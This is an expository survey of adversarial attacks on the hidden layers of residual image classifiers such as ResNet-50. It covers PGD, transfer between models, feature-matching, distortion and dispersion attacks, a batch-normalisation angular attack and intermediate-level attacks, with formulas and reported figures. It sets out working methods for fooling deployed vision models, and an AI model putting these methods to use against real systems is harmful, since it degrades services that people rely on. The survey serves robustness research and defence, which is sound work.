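# Adversarial attacks on the hidden layers of residual networks, and how their effect varies with depth

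## Adversarial perturbations, residual networks and hidden activations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model give a wrong answer. Most of this research is on image classification, where the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. For example, a neural network that correctly labels a photograph "dog" might label the perturbed version "car".

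Most attacks target the network's final output. A hidden-layer attack also changes only the image, but it targets a layer in the middle of the network. The attacker looks for a small change to the image that pushes that layer's activations away from their usual values, or towards values the attacker wants. Residual networks, the very deep image classifiers that a Microsoft group introduced in 2015, have dozens of such layers. Which layer is most exposed depends on how exposure is measured.

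### Perturbations and budgets

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length that makes the classifier assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network, so they used an approximate numerical search, which succeeded on every image they tried. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On images of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as large left it at 51%.

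Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute this weakness mainly to the networks' linear behaviour. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). Each pixel moves by only ε, but the sum has one term for every value in the image, which is 150,528 terms for a 224×224 colour image. Random noise mostly cancels out in the weighted sum. Deep networks are nonlinear, but they may be linear enough near a given image for the effect to carry over.

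Later work mostly fixes a maximum size for the change d, called the perturbation budget ε, and searches for the change within it that does the most damage. Size is usually measured with the L-infinity norm, where ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε means that no colour value of any pixel changes by more than ε. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each one to move by up to eight steps. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) treat 8/255 as the standard level in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) allow 16/255 in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks.

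### Projected gradient descent

A classifier outputs one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss for an image x with true label y is L(x, y) = −log p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss is near zero when this probability is near one and grows without limit as it approaches zero. An attack changes the image's pixels to raise the loss, while keeping fixed the weights that were trained to lower it.

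The standard way to do so is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)$$

At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign of the gradient at each pixel value shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. The attacker moves every value by a small step α in that direction, and then the projection Π cuts back any value that has left the budget around the original image. (The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 for ordinary attacks, just enough to change a pixel value by the full 16/255.

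PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no method relying only on gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

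The same paper by Mądry and colleagues turned the attack into a defence, adversarial training. For each batch of training images one first finds damaging perturbations with PGD, then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+d,\, y)\Big]$$

In 2017 their best network kept 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. By August 2024 the leading entry that Fort and Lakshminarayanan list from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, kept about 74% with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

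### Source models, victim models and transfer

PGD requires the network's weights to compute gradients. An attacker who lacks them can compute the perturbation on a different network, the source model, and apply it to the network under attack, the victim model. A perturbation transfers if it succeeds on a victim model whose internals the attacker did not use. Transfer is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of perturbed images that the victim model misclassifies. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that many perturbations transfer, even between networks trained on separate sets of images.

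An attack's success on the source model is a poor guide to how well it transfers to other models. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers. An iterative attack, essentially PGD without the random start, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16, an older design without residual blocks, on only 36.5%. A cruder attack that takes one large step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. The iterative attack probably transferred less well because its extra steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the source model. Much of the interest in hidden layers comes from the hope of avoiding this overfitting.

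### From image to class scores in a residual network

By 2015 researchers knew that deeper networks could be more accurate but had trouble training them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the deeper one made more errors (28.5% against 27.9%). It also made more errors on the training images, so overfitting could not be the reason. They then had each small group of layers compute a correction to its input instead of a whole new output, which reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%.

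Such a group is a residual block. Write h_l for the numbers that enter block l and F_l for the function that its layers compute. The block's output is then

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

The shortcut is the path that carries h_l unchanged to the addition. The equation isn't exact in the original design, because a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, follows the addition. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) later moved the ReLU inside F_l, so that the equation holds exactly in most blocks. Where a block changes the size of its input, the two terms would differ in size, so a learned linear projection of h_l replaces h_l in the sum.

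ResNet-50 is the usual test case. Its first layer is a convolution, which slides a set of 7×7-pixel filters across the image. Each filter produces one channel, a map of how strongly its pattern is present at each position. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Sixteen residual blocks follow, grouped into four stages that each have a single spatial resolution. Within each block, a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution processes the reduced set, and another 1×1 convolution increases the number again.

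| Part of ResNet-50 | Blocks | Height × width | Channels | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | – | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| First convolution | – | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Stage 1 | 3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| Stage 2 | 4 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
| Stage 3 | 6 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Stage 4 | 3 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 |

From each stage to the next, the height and width of the grid halve and the number of channels doubles, so the total number of activations halves. After the last stage, the network averages each of the 2,048 channels over its 49 positions, and one linear layer turns the averages into 1,000 class scores.

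### Activations and linear probes

A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input, written h_l(x) for layer l and image x. In a residual network, the natural place to take them is the output of each block, after the addition, because everything later in the network depends on the image only through h_l(x) at that point. Inside a block, the shortcut carries part of the signal around the layers.

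A block output in ResNet-50 has at least 100,000 numbers, and nobody can tell what they encode by looking at them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed using linear probes to study such activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier, softmax(W h_l(x) + b), trained to predict the class from a single layer's activations while the network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same system.

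On ResNet-50, probes fitted to the raw pixels of ordinary ImageNet photographs misclassified 99% of images. The error rate fell to 88% at the end of the first stage, 76% after the second, 51% after the third and 31% after the fourth. Pooling may explain part of the high error at early layers, because each channel was averaged or otherwise pooled over positions before the probe was fitted, which discards much of the information about where things are in the picture. Still, on a task this hard, an attack on an early layer has little probe accuracy to destroy, so raw drops in accuracy at different depths aren't directly comparable.

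A probe also measures only how well a linear classifier can read the class from a layer, not how much information about the class the layer contains. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, but probes improve with depth because later layers arrange the same information so that a linear classifier can use it. If an attack makes a probe fail, the class is no longer linearly readable at that layer, though a later layer may still be able to recover it.

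### The general form of a hidden-layer attack

A hidden-layer attack keeps the budget and the search method of PGD and replaces the loss:

$$\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; J\big(h_l(x+d)\big)$$

Here d is the change to the image, l is the targeted layer, and J is a loss on that layer's activations. J can be, for instance, the squared distance from the clean activations h_l(x). The attack must then start from a random d, because the gradient of this loss is zero at d = 0. An ordinary attack is the special case where l is the last layer and J is the cross-entropy.

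The attacker takes the gradient of J with respect to the activations of layer l and uses the chain rule to carry it back through layers l, l − 1 and earlier to the pixels. The layers after l don't affect this gradient, so the attacker isn't optimising for a wrong label. Whether the network produces one depends on how the later layers process the disturbed activations. Many choices of J also don't need the true label.

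Activations at different depths differ in number and scale, so the values of J are not comparable between layers. The same step size and pixel budget can still be used at every depth, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which does not change when J is multiplied by a positive constant.

In one version of the scheme, Huang, Gu and colleagues (*Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, 2018) start from a finished adversarial example and adjust it to increase the disturbance it causes at one chosen layer of the source model. In another, Fort and Lakshminarayanan train linear probes throughout a 152-layer residual network and let J be the cross-entropy of the probe at one layer.

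### Direct activation edits

In a direct activation edit, the experimenter leaves the image unchanged, stops the computation at layer l, adds a vector to h_l(x), and then runs the remaining layers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with changing the input, using a network whose output is w·φ(x), a weighted sum of its activations φ(x). A change δ to the input gives w·φ(x + δ), while an edit gives w·(φ(x) + δ). A hidden-layer attack changes the input, so it always produces activations of the form φ(x + δ), whatever its loss. Szegedy and colleagues had already attacked layers separately, keeping a pool of adversarial examples for each layer's outputs and training the layers above on them.

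A result about edits to hidden activations can mislead about pixel attacks, and vice versa. An attacker who controls only the pixels can produce only the activations that some image within the budget produces, while an edit can set activations to values that no image produces. A layer that looks fragile under edits may therefore be quite safe from pixel attacks. The budgets are also in different units. Gupta and colleagues allowed edits of 0.25 to 1.0 per activation in an 18-layer residual network, and those figures have no fixed relation to 8/255 of a pixel's range.

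Image perturbations and edits to hidden activations also differ in how they transfer between networks. Suppose a second network computes exactly the same outputs as the first, but with its activations multiplied by an invertible matrix Q⁻¹ and its final weights adjusted to compensate. Any change to the image then has the same effect on both networks' outputs. But adding an edit δ to the hidden activations shifts the first network's output by w·δ, where w is its final weight vector, and the second's by w·(Qδ), and these shifts generally differ. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the edit that harms the first network most is as likely to help the second as to harm it, and its typical effect there is a fraction √(2/(πH)) of the original. For H = 2,048, the width of ResNet-50's last stage, this is just under 2%. Two real networks won't differ by a random rotation, so the number is only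 an illustration, but the example shows why edits made inside one network are a poor substitute for attacks meant to transfer to another.

### Four meanings of "most exposed"

A claim that some depth of a residual network is the most exposed can refer to at least four quantities, each with its own procedure:

- Damage to the attacked network's output: run the perturbed images through the whole network and count how many correct labels become wrong.
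- Damage to what the targeted layer itself encodes: train a linear probe on that layer's clean activations and record how far its accuracy falls on the perturbed images.
- Transfer to victim models: compute the perturbations at one layer of a source model and record the attack success rate on other networks.
- The need for retraining: retrain some layers on attacked images with the others frozen, and record how much accuracy under attack the network gains.

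There is no reason to expect one depth to rank highest on all four measures. A probe's weights are separate from those of the network's later layers, so an attack can make the probe fail while those layers still produce the right label. A disturbance that hardly affects the probe can also grow in later layers and lead to a wrong label. Retraining differs most from the other measures because it concerns a layer's weights, not the activations that a particular attack disturbs there. A layer may need new weights because of damage that began several blocks earlier.

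## Attacks that push activations towards or away from a reference

The simplest choices of J depend only on activations. The attacker picks a reference, such as another image's activations or the clean activations of the same image, and changes the pixels so that h_l(x + d) moves towards or away from it. These losses don't require the true label, and most require only the weights up to the targeted layer.

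### Matching another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image x and a guide image g from another class, and looked for a small change to x that gives it the guide's activations:

$$\min_{\|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|h_l(x+d) - h_l(g)\|_2^2$$

They usually set ε to 10/255 and picked the source and guide images at random. They used L-BFGS-B instead of PGD. L-BFGS-B is a slower solver that estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients and keeps each pixel within its allowed range. Their main network was CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier without residual blocks. When they targeted its second-to-last layer, FC7, the network assigned the guide's class to 95 of 100 perturbed images and the source's class to none.

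Sabour and colleagues measured how much distance remained between the activations of the perturbed image and the guide, since an image given the guide's label might have only just crossed into its class. At FC7, the remaining distance averaged 12% of the original distance between source and guide. In 71% of cases, the perturbed image also had the same three nearest neighbours at that layer as the guide. The attack worked much less well at the second convolution, where 66% of the distance remained at 10/255 and 45% at 25/255, probably partly because a pixel change has passed through very few layers by then.

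Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples doesn't seem to cover this attack. Sabour and colleagues ran the same attack on a linear approximation of the network around the source image. The resulting images stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide, whereas attacking the full network reduced this to 50% or less even at the second convolution, given a large enough budget. The attack also worked on untrained networks. With random orthogonal weights, the remaining distance at FC7 was again 12%, and with ordinary random weights it was 26%. The ability to match activations therefore seems to come at least partly from the architecture.

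The method had trouble with low-resolution images and handwritten characters, some of which needed such a large budget that traces of the guide became visible. It also often stalled at FC7 in a network fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, although matching the class scores still worked. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of the perturbed images on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

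The reference doesn't have to come from an image. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar attack that can use any vector as its target and stops once the distance to it falls below a threshold. But if the vector is chosen freely, there may be no image within the perturbation budget whose activations come close to it.

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, adapted matching to transfer. Their Activation Attack minimises the distance J(x_k) = ‖h_l(x_k) − h_l(t)‖₂ to a target image t, using gradient signs with momentum:

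$$m_{k+1} = m_k + \frac{\nabla J(x_k)}{\|\nabla J(x_k)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{k+1})\big)$$

Here m is a running sum of past gradients, each scaled to the same size, so a direction that recurs from step to step outweighs one that appears once. The attack takes ten steps of ε/10, so the total change cannot exceed the budget, and clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

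To choose t, Inkawhich and colleagues used a library of test images, 100 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for ImageNet. For each source image, they drew a target class at random, then took the library image of that class whose activations at layer l were furthest from the source's. A nearer image would be easier to match, but a small perturbation rarely moves the source's activations all the way to the target's. The direction of movement therefore probably matters more than the end point, and a distant target gives a direction that leads well away from the source.

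The attacker needs the source model's weights up to layer l and some images of the target class. The perturbation can produce that class on a victim model only if the two networks compute similar features and the class lies in a similar direction from the source image in both. These conditions seem to hold on CIFAR-10. When the perturbations were computed on DenseNet-121 with a budget of 0.07 of the pixel range (about 18/255), ResNet-50 misclassified 91.5% of the images and assigned 75.1% to the target class. Applying the same momentum steps to the cross-entropy instead produced the target class on 42.5% of the images.

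On ImageNet, the attack still caused errors on 80.6% of images, compared with 47.8% for the cross-entropy version, but only 2.6% were classified as the target class. Poor transfer is only part of the reason, since the attack also often missed the target class on the source model, DenseNet-121. Of the images that reached the target class there, 8.6% also reached it on ResNet-50, so at most about 30% of all images can have reached it on DenseNet-121. Inkawhich and colleagues found that classes were poorly separated at every layer they examined in the ImageNet network, so moving towards one image does not necessarily mean moving towards its class. They suggest aiming at the average of many target-class images instead. The best layer to target also differed between the two datasets.

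### Moving away from the clean activations

An attacker who doesn't care which wrong answer the network gives can do without a second image. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, maximise what they call neural representation distortion, the distance between the perturbed and the clean activations:

$$\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|h_l(x+d) - h_l(x)\|_2$$

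The attacker records h_l(x), adds random noise to the image to get a nonzero gradient, and then runs PGD on this distance. Naseer and colleagues ran up to 100 iterations. They arrived at this loss after observing an ordinary iterative attack on Inception-v3, a network without residual blocks. As the attack ran longer, the hidden-layer distortion shrank and the perturbations transferred less well to another network, which suggested that raising the distortion directly might help transfer.

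They targeted the layer conv3-3 of VGG-16, roughly halfway through its convolutional layers, with a budget of 16/255. The perturbations reduced the accuracy of a 152-layer residual network from 96.1% to 15.6%. The best competing attack computed on VGG-16 reduced it to 20.6%. That attack optimises the final output and randomly transforms the image at each step. The gap was wider on Inception-v3, where the accuracies were 5.1% and 12.9%.

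Because the loss involves no classes, it also applies to networks that don't classify whole images. Perturbations computed from VGG-16's activations reduced the score of RetinaNet, an object detector, from 53.8 to 5.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection precision. They also reduced the accuracy of SegNet, which labels each pixel of a street scene, from 79.7% of pixels to 32.6%.

The method did much worse against adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues was 87.0% accurate under the attack and 87.6% accurate on clean images. The output-based attacks that Naseer and colleagues transferred to it were hardly more effective. But on an ImageNet network trained on adversarial examples from several models, accuracy was 75.3% under the distance loss and 56.3% under the best output-based attack. Naseer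 and colleagues attribute this to their loss ignoring where the classifier's decision boundaries lie.

Naseer and colleagues also state that residual and Inception networks cannot be distorted enough within the budget to serve as source models, which would rule the method out for ResNet-50. A later experiment suggests that this claim is too strong. Ghose, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks*, started from random perturbations and increased the deviation they caused at a randomly chosen layer of a residual network. This lowered ResNet-50's own accuracy from 76.1% to 25.4% with a budget of under 2/255, so a residual network's activations can evidently be moved far enough to make that network fail. VGG-16 may still be the better source model for transfer, which was the main interest of Naseer and colleagues.

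A distance loss counts movement in every direction equally, including directions that have no effect on later layers. One remedy is to push activations in a direction already known to cause errors. Huang and colleagues get this direction from an existing adversarial example.

### Flattening a feature map

A convolutional layer's activations are informative because they vary: a channel is high where its pattern appears and low elsewhere. Lu and colleagues' dispersion reduction, described in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), removes this variation by minimising the standard deviation of the layer's activations:

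$$\min_{\|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathrm{std}\big(h_l(x+d)\big)$$

At each iteration the attacker runs the image through the network up to layer l, computes the standard deviation of all the activations there, and changes the pixels to lower it. The gradient pulls each activation towards the overall mean in proportion to its distance from it. An earlier version of the work, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), notes that the optimum is a map in which every activation has the same value. The attacker needs no label or second image. Unlike the distance loss, the method also needs no stored copy of the clean activations, and no random start because the gradient at the clean image is generally not zero.

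Replacing a layer's activations with their mean harms later units that depend on contrasts between those activations. Suppose that a layer has four activations, 0, 1, 2 and 9, and that a later unit subtracts the first three from the fourth. The attack replaces all four with their mean of 3, so the unit's value falls from 6 to −6. A unit that adds up the four activations is unaffected, because its value is 12 before and after. Lu and colleagues' argument that the attack always reduces an output that is large for natural images, whether a class score or a detector's response, therefore can't hold for every unit. Experiments are needed to determine how much the attack harms a whole network.

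An attacker can't use the loss to choose the resulting label. The loss also works better at some layers than at others. The earlier version reports the best transfer from conv3-3 in VGG-16, the layer Naseer and colleagues used, and from a layer in the second stage of a 152-layer residual network.

### Disrupting every layer at once

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA: Feature Disruptive Attack*, avoid choosing a layer by attacking all of them together. Their method tries to weaken the activations that support the network's current prediction and strengthen the rest. Finding out exactly which activations support a prediction is difficult, so they use a rough rule. At each position in a layer they average the clean activations over all channels. Activations above this average go into the supporting set S_i, and those below it go into the other set, N_i. The loss for layer i compares the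 Euclidean lengths of the two groups on the perturbed image:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \log \big\|h_i(x+d)\big|_{N_i}\big\|_2 - \log \big\|h_i(x+d)\big|_{S_i}\big\|_2$$

The attacker fixes the sets using the clean image, then takes PGD steps to increase the sum of these losses over every nonlinearity in the network. The logarithms make each term depend only on the ratio of the two lengths, so a layer with large activations doesn't dominate the sum.

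Suppose the activations 0, 1, 2 and 9 now belong to four channels at one position. Their average is 3, so only the 9 counts as supporting. Dispersion reduction would be finished once all four equalled 3. The Feature Disruptive Attack would keep pushing the first three up and the fourth down until the originally weak channels dominated. A drawback is that the attacker must know the weights of the whole network, though still not the label. The rule for S_i is also only an approximation, as Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge, because a strong activation may have nothing to do with the prediction.

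Their main argument for attacking the activations is that output-based attacks leave much of the clean image's content inside the network. They checked this with feature inversion, which searches for an image that would produce a given layer's activations, while penalizing unnatural-looking results. They applied it layer by layer in VGG-16 to a clean image, a PGD example aimed at the class the network considered least likely, and an example from their own Feature Disruptive Attack. The images recovered from the PGD example closely resembled those from the clean image, even though the network's label had changed. In the images recovered from the Feature Disruptive Attack example, the clean image's content had largely disappeared by the later layers. They found the same contrast at a late layer of Inception-v3.

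Besides showing reconstructed images, which are only illustrations, Ganeshan and colleagues measured the cosine distance between clean and perturbed activations just before the final linear layer, on 1,000 images with a budget of 8/255. A distance of 0 means the activations point in the same direction, and 1 means they are perpendicular. On a 152-layer residual network, three versions of PGD gave distances of 0.37 to 0.60, while their Feature Disruptive Attack gave 0.81. The gap was much smaller on Inception-v3, with 0.41 to 0.51 for PGD and 0.55 for the Feature Disruptive Attack. PGD therefore changes these activations considerably, by an amount that depends on the network.

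Sabour and colleagues earlier found something similar in CaffeNet. Of the FC7 units that were active for either the clean or the perturbed image, 39% were active for both after an attack on the label, compared with 12% after matching another image. At the third convolutional layer, the figures were 85% and 60%. An attack on the output seems to leave early activations mostly in place and mainly change later ones.

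Ganeshan and colleagues observe that, with this content remaining, PGD often changes the label to a closely related class, or to a very different one while the original class keeps a fairly high probability. For each misclassified image, they propose recording the original label's rank among the network's predictions after the attack and the new label's rank before it. A system that writes captions or transfers artistic style from hidden activations may also keep working on a PGD example, whereas their own attack disrupted both tasks without access to the network that performed them.

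### A label-free attack on batch normalisation

Ghose and colleagues measure change differently, by the angle between clean and perturbed activations. Their reasoning depends on batch normalisation, a standard component of residual networks that subtracts from each activation its average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation. They leave out the learned rescaling that usually follows, so each of the d activations in the layer has mean 0 and variance 1, and the squared length of the activation vector z averages d. If most vectors have close to this length, they lie near a sphere of radius √d centred on the origin, and the point on the sphere farthest from z is −z.

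The natural way to move towards −z is to reduce the cosine between the perturbed and the clean activations. But the cosine is at its maximum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero. Ghose and colleagues get round this in two phases of 20 steps each:

1. Reduce the length ‖z‖. A straight line from z to −z passes through the inside of the sphere, so shortening z starts the movement in roughly the right direction.
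2. Reduce the cosine ⟨z₀, z⟩ / (‖z₀‖‖z‖), where z₀ is the clean vector.

At each step they average the gradient signs from the two deepest layers available to the attacker. In the main experiments the attacker knows only the first three-quarters of the network, which in ResNet-50 means 12 of the 16 blocks. The budgets of 0.03 and 0.1 apply to pixel values that have been divided by their standard deviation, so they correspond to only about 1.7/255 and 5.7/255.

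For comparison, Ghose and colleagues trained residual networks without batch normalisation, using a method called Fixup that relies on careful initial weights instead. The accuracies were as follows, in per cent:

| Perturbation | Needs the label | ResNet-50, 1.7/255 | ResNet-50, 5.7/255 | Fixup ResNet-50, 1.7/255 | Fixup ResNet-50, 5.7/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | 75.8 | 73.6 | 73.3 | 71.6 |
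| Angular attack | No | 14.0 | 0.4 | 72.9 | 61.7 |
| One gradient step | Yes | 8.2 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| PGD | Yes | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.006 |

PGD, which uses the label and the whole network, remains much stronger than the angular attack. The angular attack uses neither, yet it severely degrades ResNet-50's performance, while at the smaller budget it harms the Fixup network hardly more than random noise does. Ghose and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation contributes to this vulnerability. They also found that the lengths of deep activations varied much more in the Fixup networks than in the ordinary ones, as their explanation predicts.

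Other results make the role of batch normalisation less clear. Attacking layers of ResNet-50 with no direct linear relation to a batch-normalised layer gave an accuracy of 17.3% at 1.7/255, instead of 14.0%. The attack weakened only slightly, even though it is supposed to depend on the geometry of the normalised layer. Moving first towards the activations of an image from another class worked about equally well, with an accuracy of 13.6%. Fixup networks might resist label-free attacks on hidden layers in general, for reasons unrelated to the sphere. Running the plain distance attack on them would help settle this.

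The attack needs access to fairly deep layers. With a budget of 1.7/255, ResNet-50 kept 65.5% accuracy when the attacker could use 8 blocks, 38.1% with 10 and about 3% with 15. Accuracy with 12 blocks was 8.6% in this series but 14.0% in the main experiment, so differences of a few points between neighbouring blocks mean little.

An attacker may have this kind of access when a company builds on a public network and retrains only its last layers. Ghose and colleagues retrained the last stage and the classifier of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and attacked it using the unchanged earlier blocks. Their attack reduced accuracy from 71.2% to 2.3%, while a single gradient step that used the label and the full network reduced it to 29.3%. The attack also reduced the accuracy of several adversarially trained networks more than a single gradient step did, but a single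 step is a weak baseline for networks trained to withstand PGD.

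## Attacks guided by directions, hidden-layer classifiers or neuron importance

The losses described so far either treat all changes in the activations alike or use a rough rule about which activations matter. An attacker who knows the image's label and has the whole source model can find out more about which changes affect the class, and can then concentrate on those. Several attacks of this kind maximise a loss with the same simple form:

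$$J = w \cdot h_l(x+d)$$

Here w holds one fixed number per activation, which the attacker computes before the attack starts. The number is positive if the attacker wants to raise the activation and negative if the attacker wants to lower it. The attacks differ mainly in how they obtain w.

### Following an existing adversarial example

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, take w from an adversarial example that an ordinary attack has already found for the same image. Their Intermediate Level Attack has three steps:

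1. Run an ordinary attack on the source model to get an adversarial example x′.
2. Record the guide v = h_l(x′) − h_l(x), the change that x′ causes at the targeted layer.
3. Return to the clean image and search for the perturbation d that maximises v · (h_l(x+d) − h_l(x)), using gradient signs and the usual pixel budget.

The new search starts from the clean image and uses x′ only for its direction, although Huang and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning the adversarial example.

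They argue that v is probably not the ideal direction for fooling other networks but must be a reasonable guess, because ordinary adversarial examples transfer far better than random noise. Larger disturbances also tend to transfer better. The budget limits how large a perturbation can be in the image, but two perturbations with the same budget can disturb a hidden layer by very different amounts. Deviating somewhat from v may therefore be worthwhile if it makes the disturbance much larger.

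For example, suppose that a layer has only two activations and that v = (1, 2). One perturbation changes the activations by (3, 0) and another by (1, 2). The lengths of these changes are 3 and 2.24, so a distance loss prefers the first. Their projections on the guide, which are their dot products with v divided by the length of v, are 1.34 and 2.24, so the attack of Huang and colleagues prefers the second. (Dividing by the length of v doesn't affect which perturbation is best, so the attack leaves it out.)

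The projection loss still allows large deviations from the guide. A change of (6, 0) has a projection of 2.68 and would beat (1, 2), even though it is 63° away from v. Huang and colleagues therefore also propose a flexible loss, which rewards size and direction separately. With Δ for the change in activations, it is

$$J = \alpha\,\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\|v\|_2} + \frac{\Delta \cdot v}{\|\Delta\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

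The second term is the cosine of the angle between Δ and v. In the example, (3, 0) scores 1.34α + 0.45 and (1, 2) scores α + 1, so the longer change scores higher only if α is above about 1.62.

In practice, the flexible loss added little to the projection loss. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of three victim models by only about one percentage point more, and the best α differed for each model. The projection loss itself made a large difference. With an 18-layer residual network as the source model and a budget of about 4/255, 20 steps of an ordinary iterative attack reduced the accuracy of GoogLeNet, a network without residual blocks, to 58.6%. Ten ordinary steps followed by ten steps on the projection loss reduced it to 35.8%. The source model's own accuracy under attack rose from 3.3% to 7.6%, so the attack transferred better but was slightly weaker on the source model. The gain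 was smaller when the ordinary attack already used momentum. In that case, adding the projection loss lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 45.1% to 37.7%.

The attack's success depends on its guide, v. When Huang and colleagues replaced v with the change caused by a perturbation that fooled all four of their networks at once, the attack transferred substantially better. A real attacker couldn't compute this guide without the victim models, but the result gave a reason to look for better guides within the source model.

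### Learning the direction from a whole attack

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, ran an iterative attack for different numbers of steps and used each result as the guide for the Intermediate Level Attack. The guided attack transferred best with guides from about ten steps and worse with guides from 100, even though the iterative attack alone transferred better when run for longer. Li and colleagues conclude that the early steps overfit less to the source model.

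Their attack uses all the steps. At each step t of the ordinary attack they record the activations h_t and the cross-entropy loss L_t, and then fit a linear model that predicts the loss from the change in activations since the clean image:

$$\min_w \; \sum_t \big(w \cdot (h_t - h_0) - L_t\big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|_2^2$$

The fitted w estimates how much each activation contributes to the loss, and the attack then maximises w · h_l(x+d). The penalty λ is needed because a layer has far more activations than the ordinary attack has steps, so without it infinitely many choices of w would fit equally well. If the ordinary attack has only one step, the result is the same as the Intermediate Level Attack.

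For most of their experiments, Li and colleagues let λ go to infinity and divide each change by its length. The solution then has a simple form, up to a constant factor:

$$w \propto \sum_t L_t\,\frac{h_t - h_0}{\|h_t - h_0\|_2}$$

This is a sum of the directions the attack passed through, weighted by the loss at each step. Suppose an early step changed two activations by (1, 0) with a loss of 1, and the last step changed them by (1, 2) with a loss of 3. The guide is then proportional to (2.34, 2.68), whereas the Intermediate Level Attack would use (1, 2). On CIFAR-100, attacks guided by this sum fooled the victim models on 79.4% of images on average, compared with 79.6% for the best finite λ. The regression therefore seems to matter very little, and the benefit comes from including the earlier steps.

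The table shows average success rates on ten ImageNet victim models, with perturbations computed on ResNet-50, in per cent.

| Budget | Ordinary iterative attack | Intermediate Level Attack | Li and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 8/255 | 25.3 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| about 13/255 | 41.1 | 79.7 | 81.6 |
| about 26/255 | 55.3 | 94.9 | 95.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from moving the attack to a hidden layer. The better guide adds four points at the smallest budget and almost nothing at the largest, where there is little left to gain.

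An attack that transfers well isn't necessarily a good guide. Adding momentum raised the ordinary attack's own success rate from 25.3% to 34.9% at the smallest budget, but when the attack was used to guide the 2020 method, the success rate was 57.5% with momentum and 60.4% without it. Pooling ten steps from the ordinary attack with ten from PGD gave 62.8%. This fits Li and colleagues' view that a variety of directions helps.

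### Perturbation decay

Both of these attacks first fix a guiding direction, then search for a large disturbance along it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* that the disturbance inevitably drifts away from that direction during the search, and that this drift weakens the attack.
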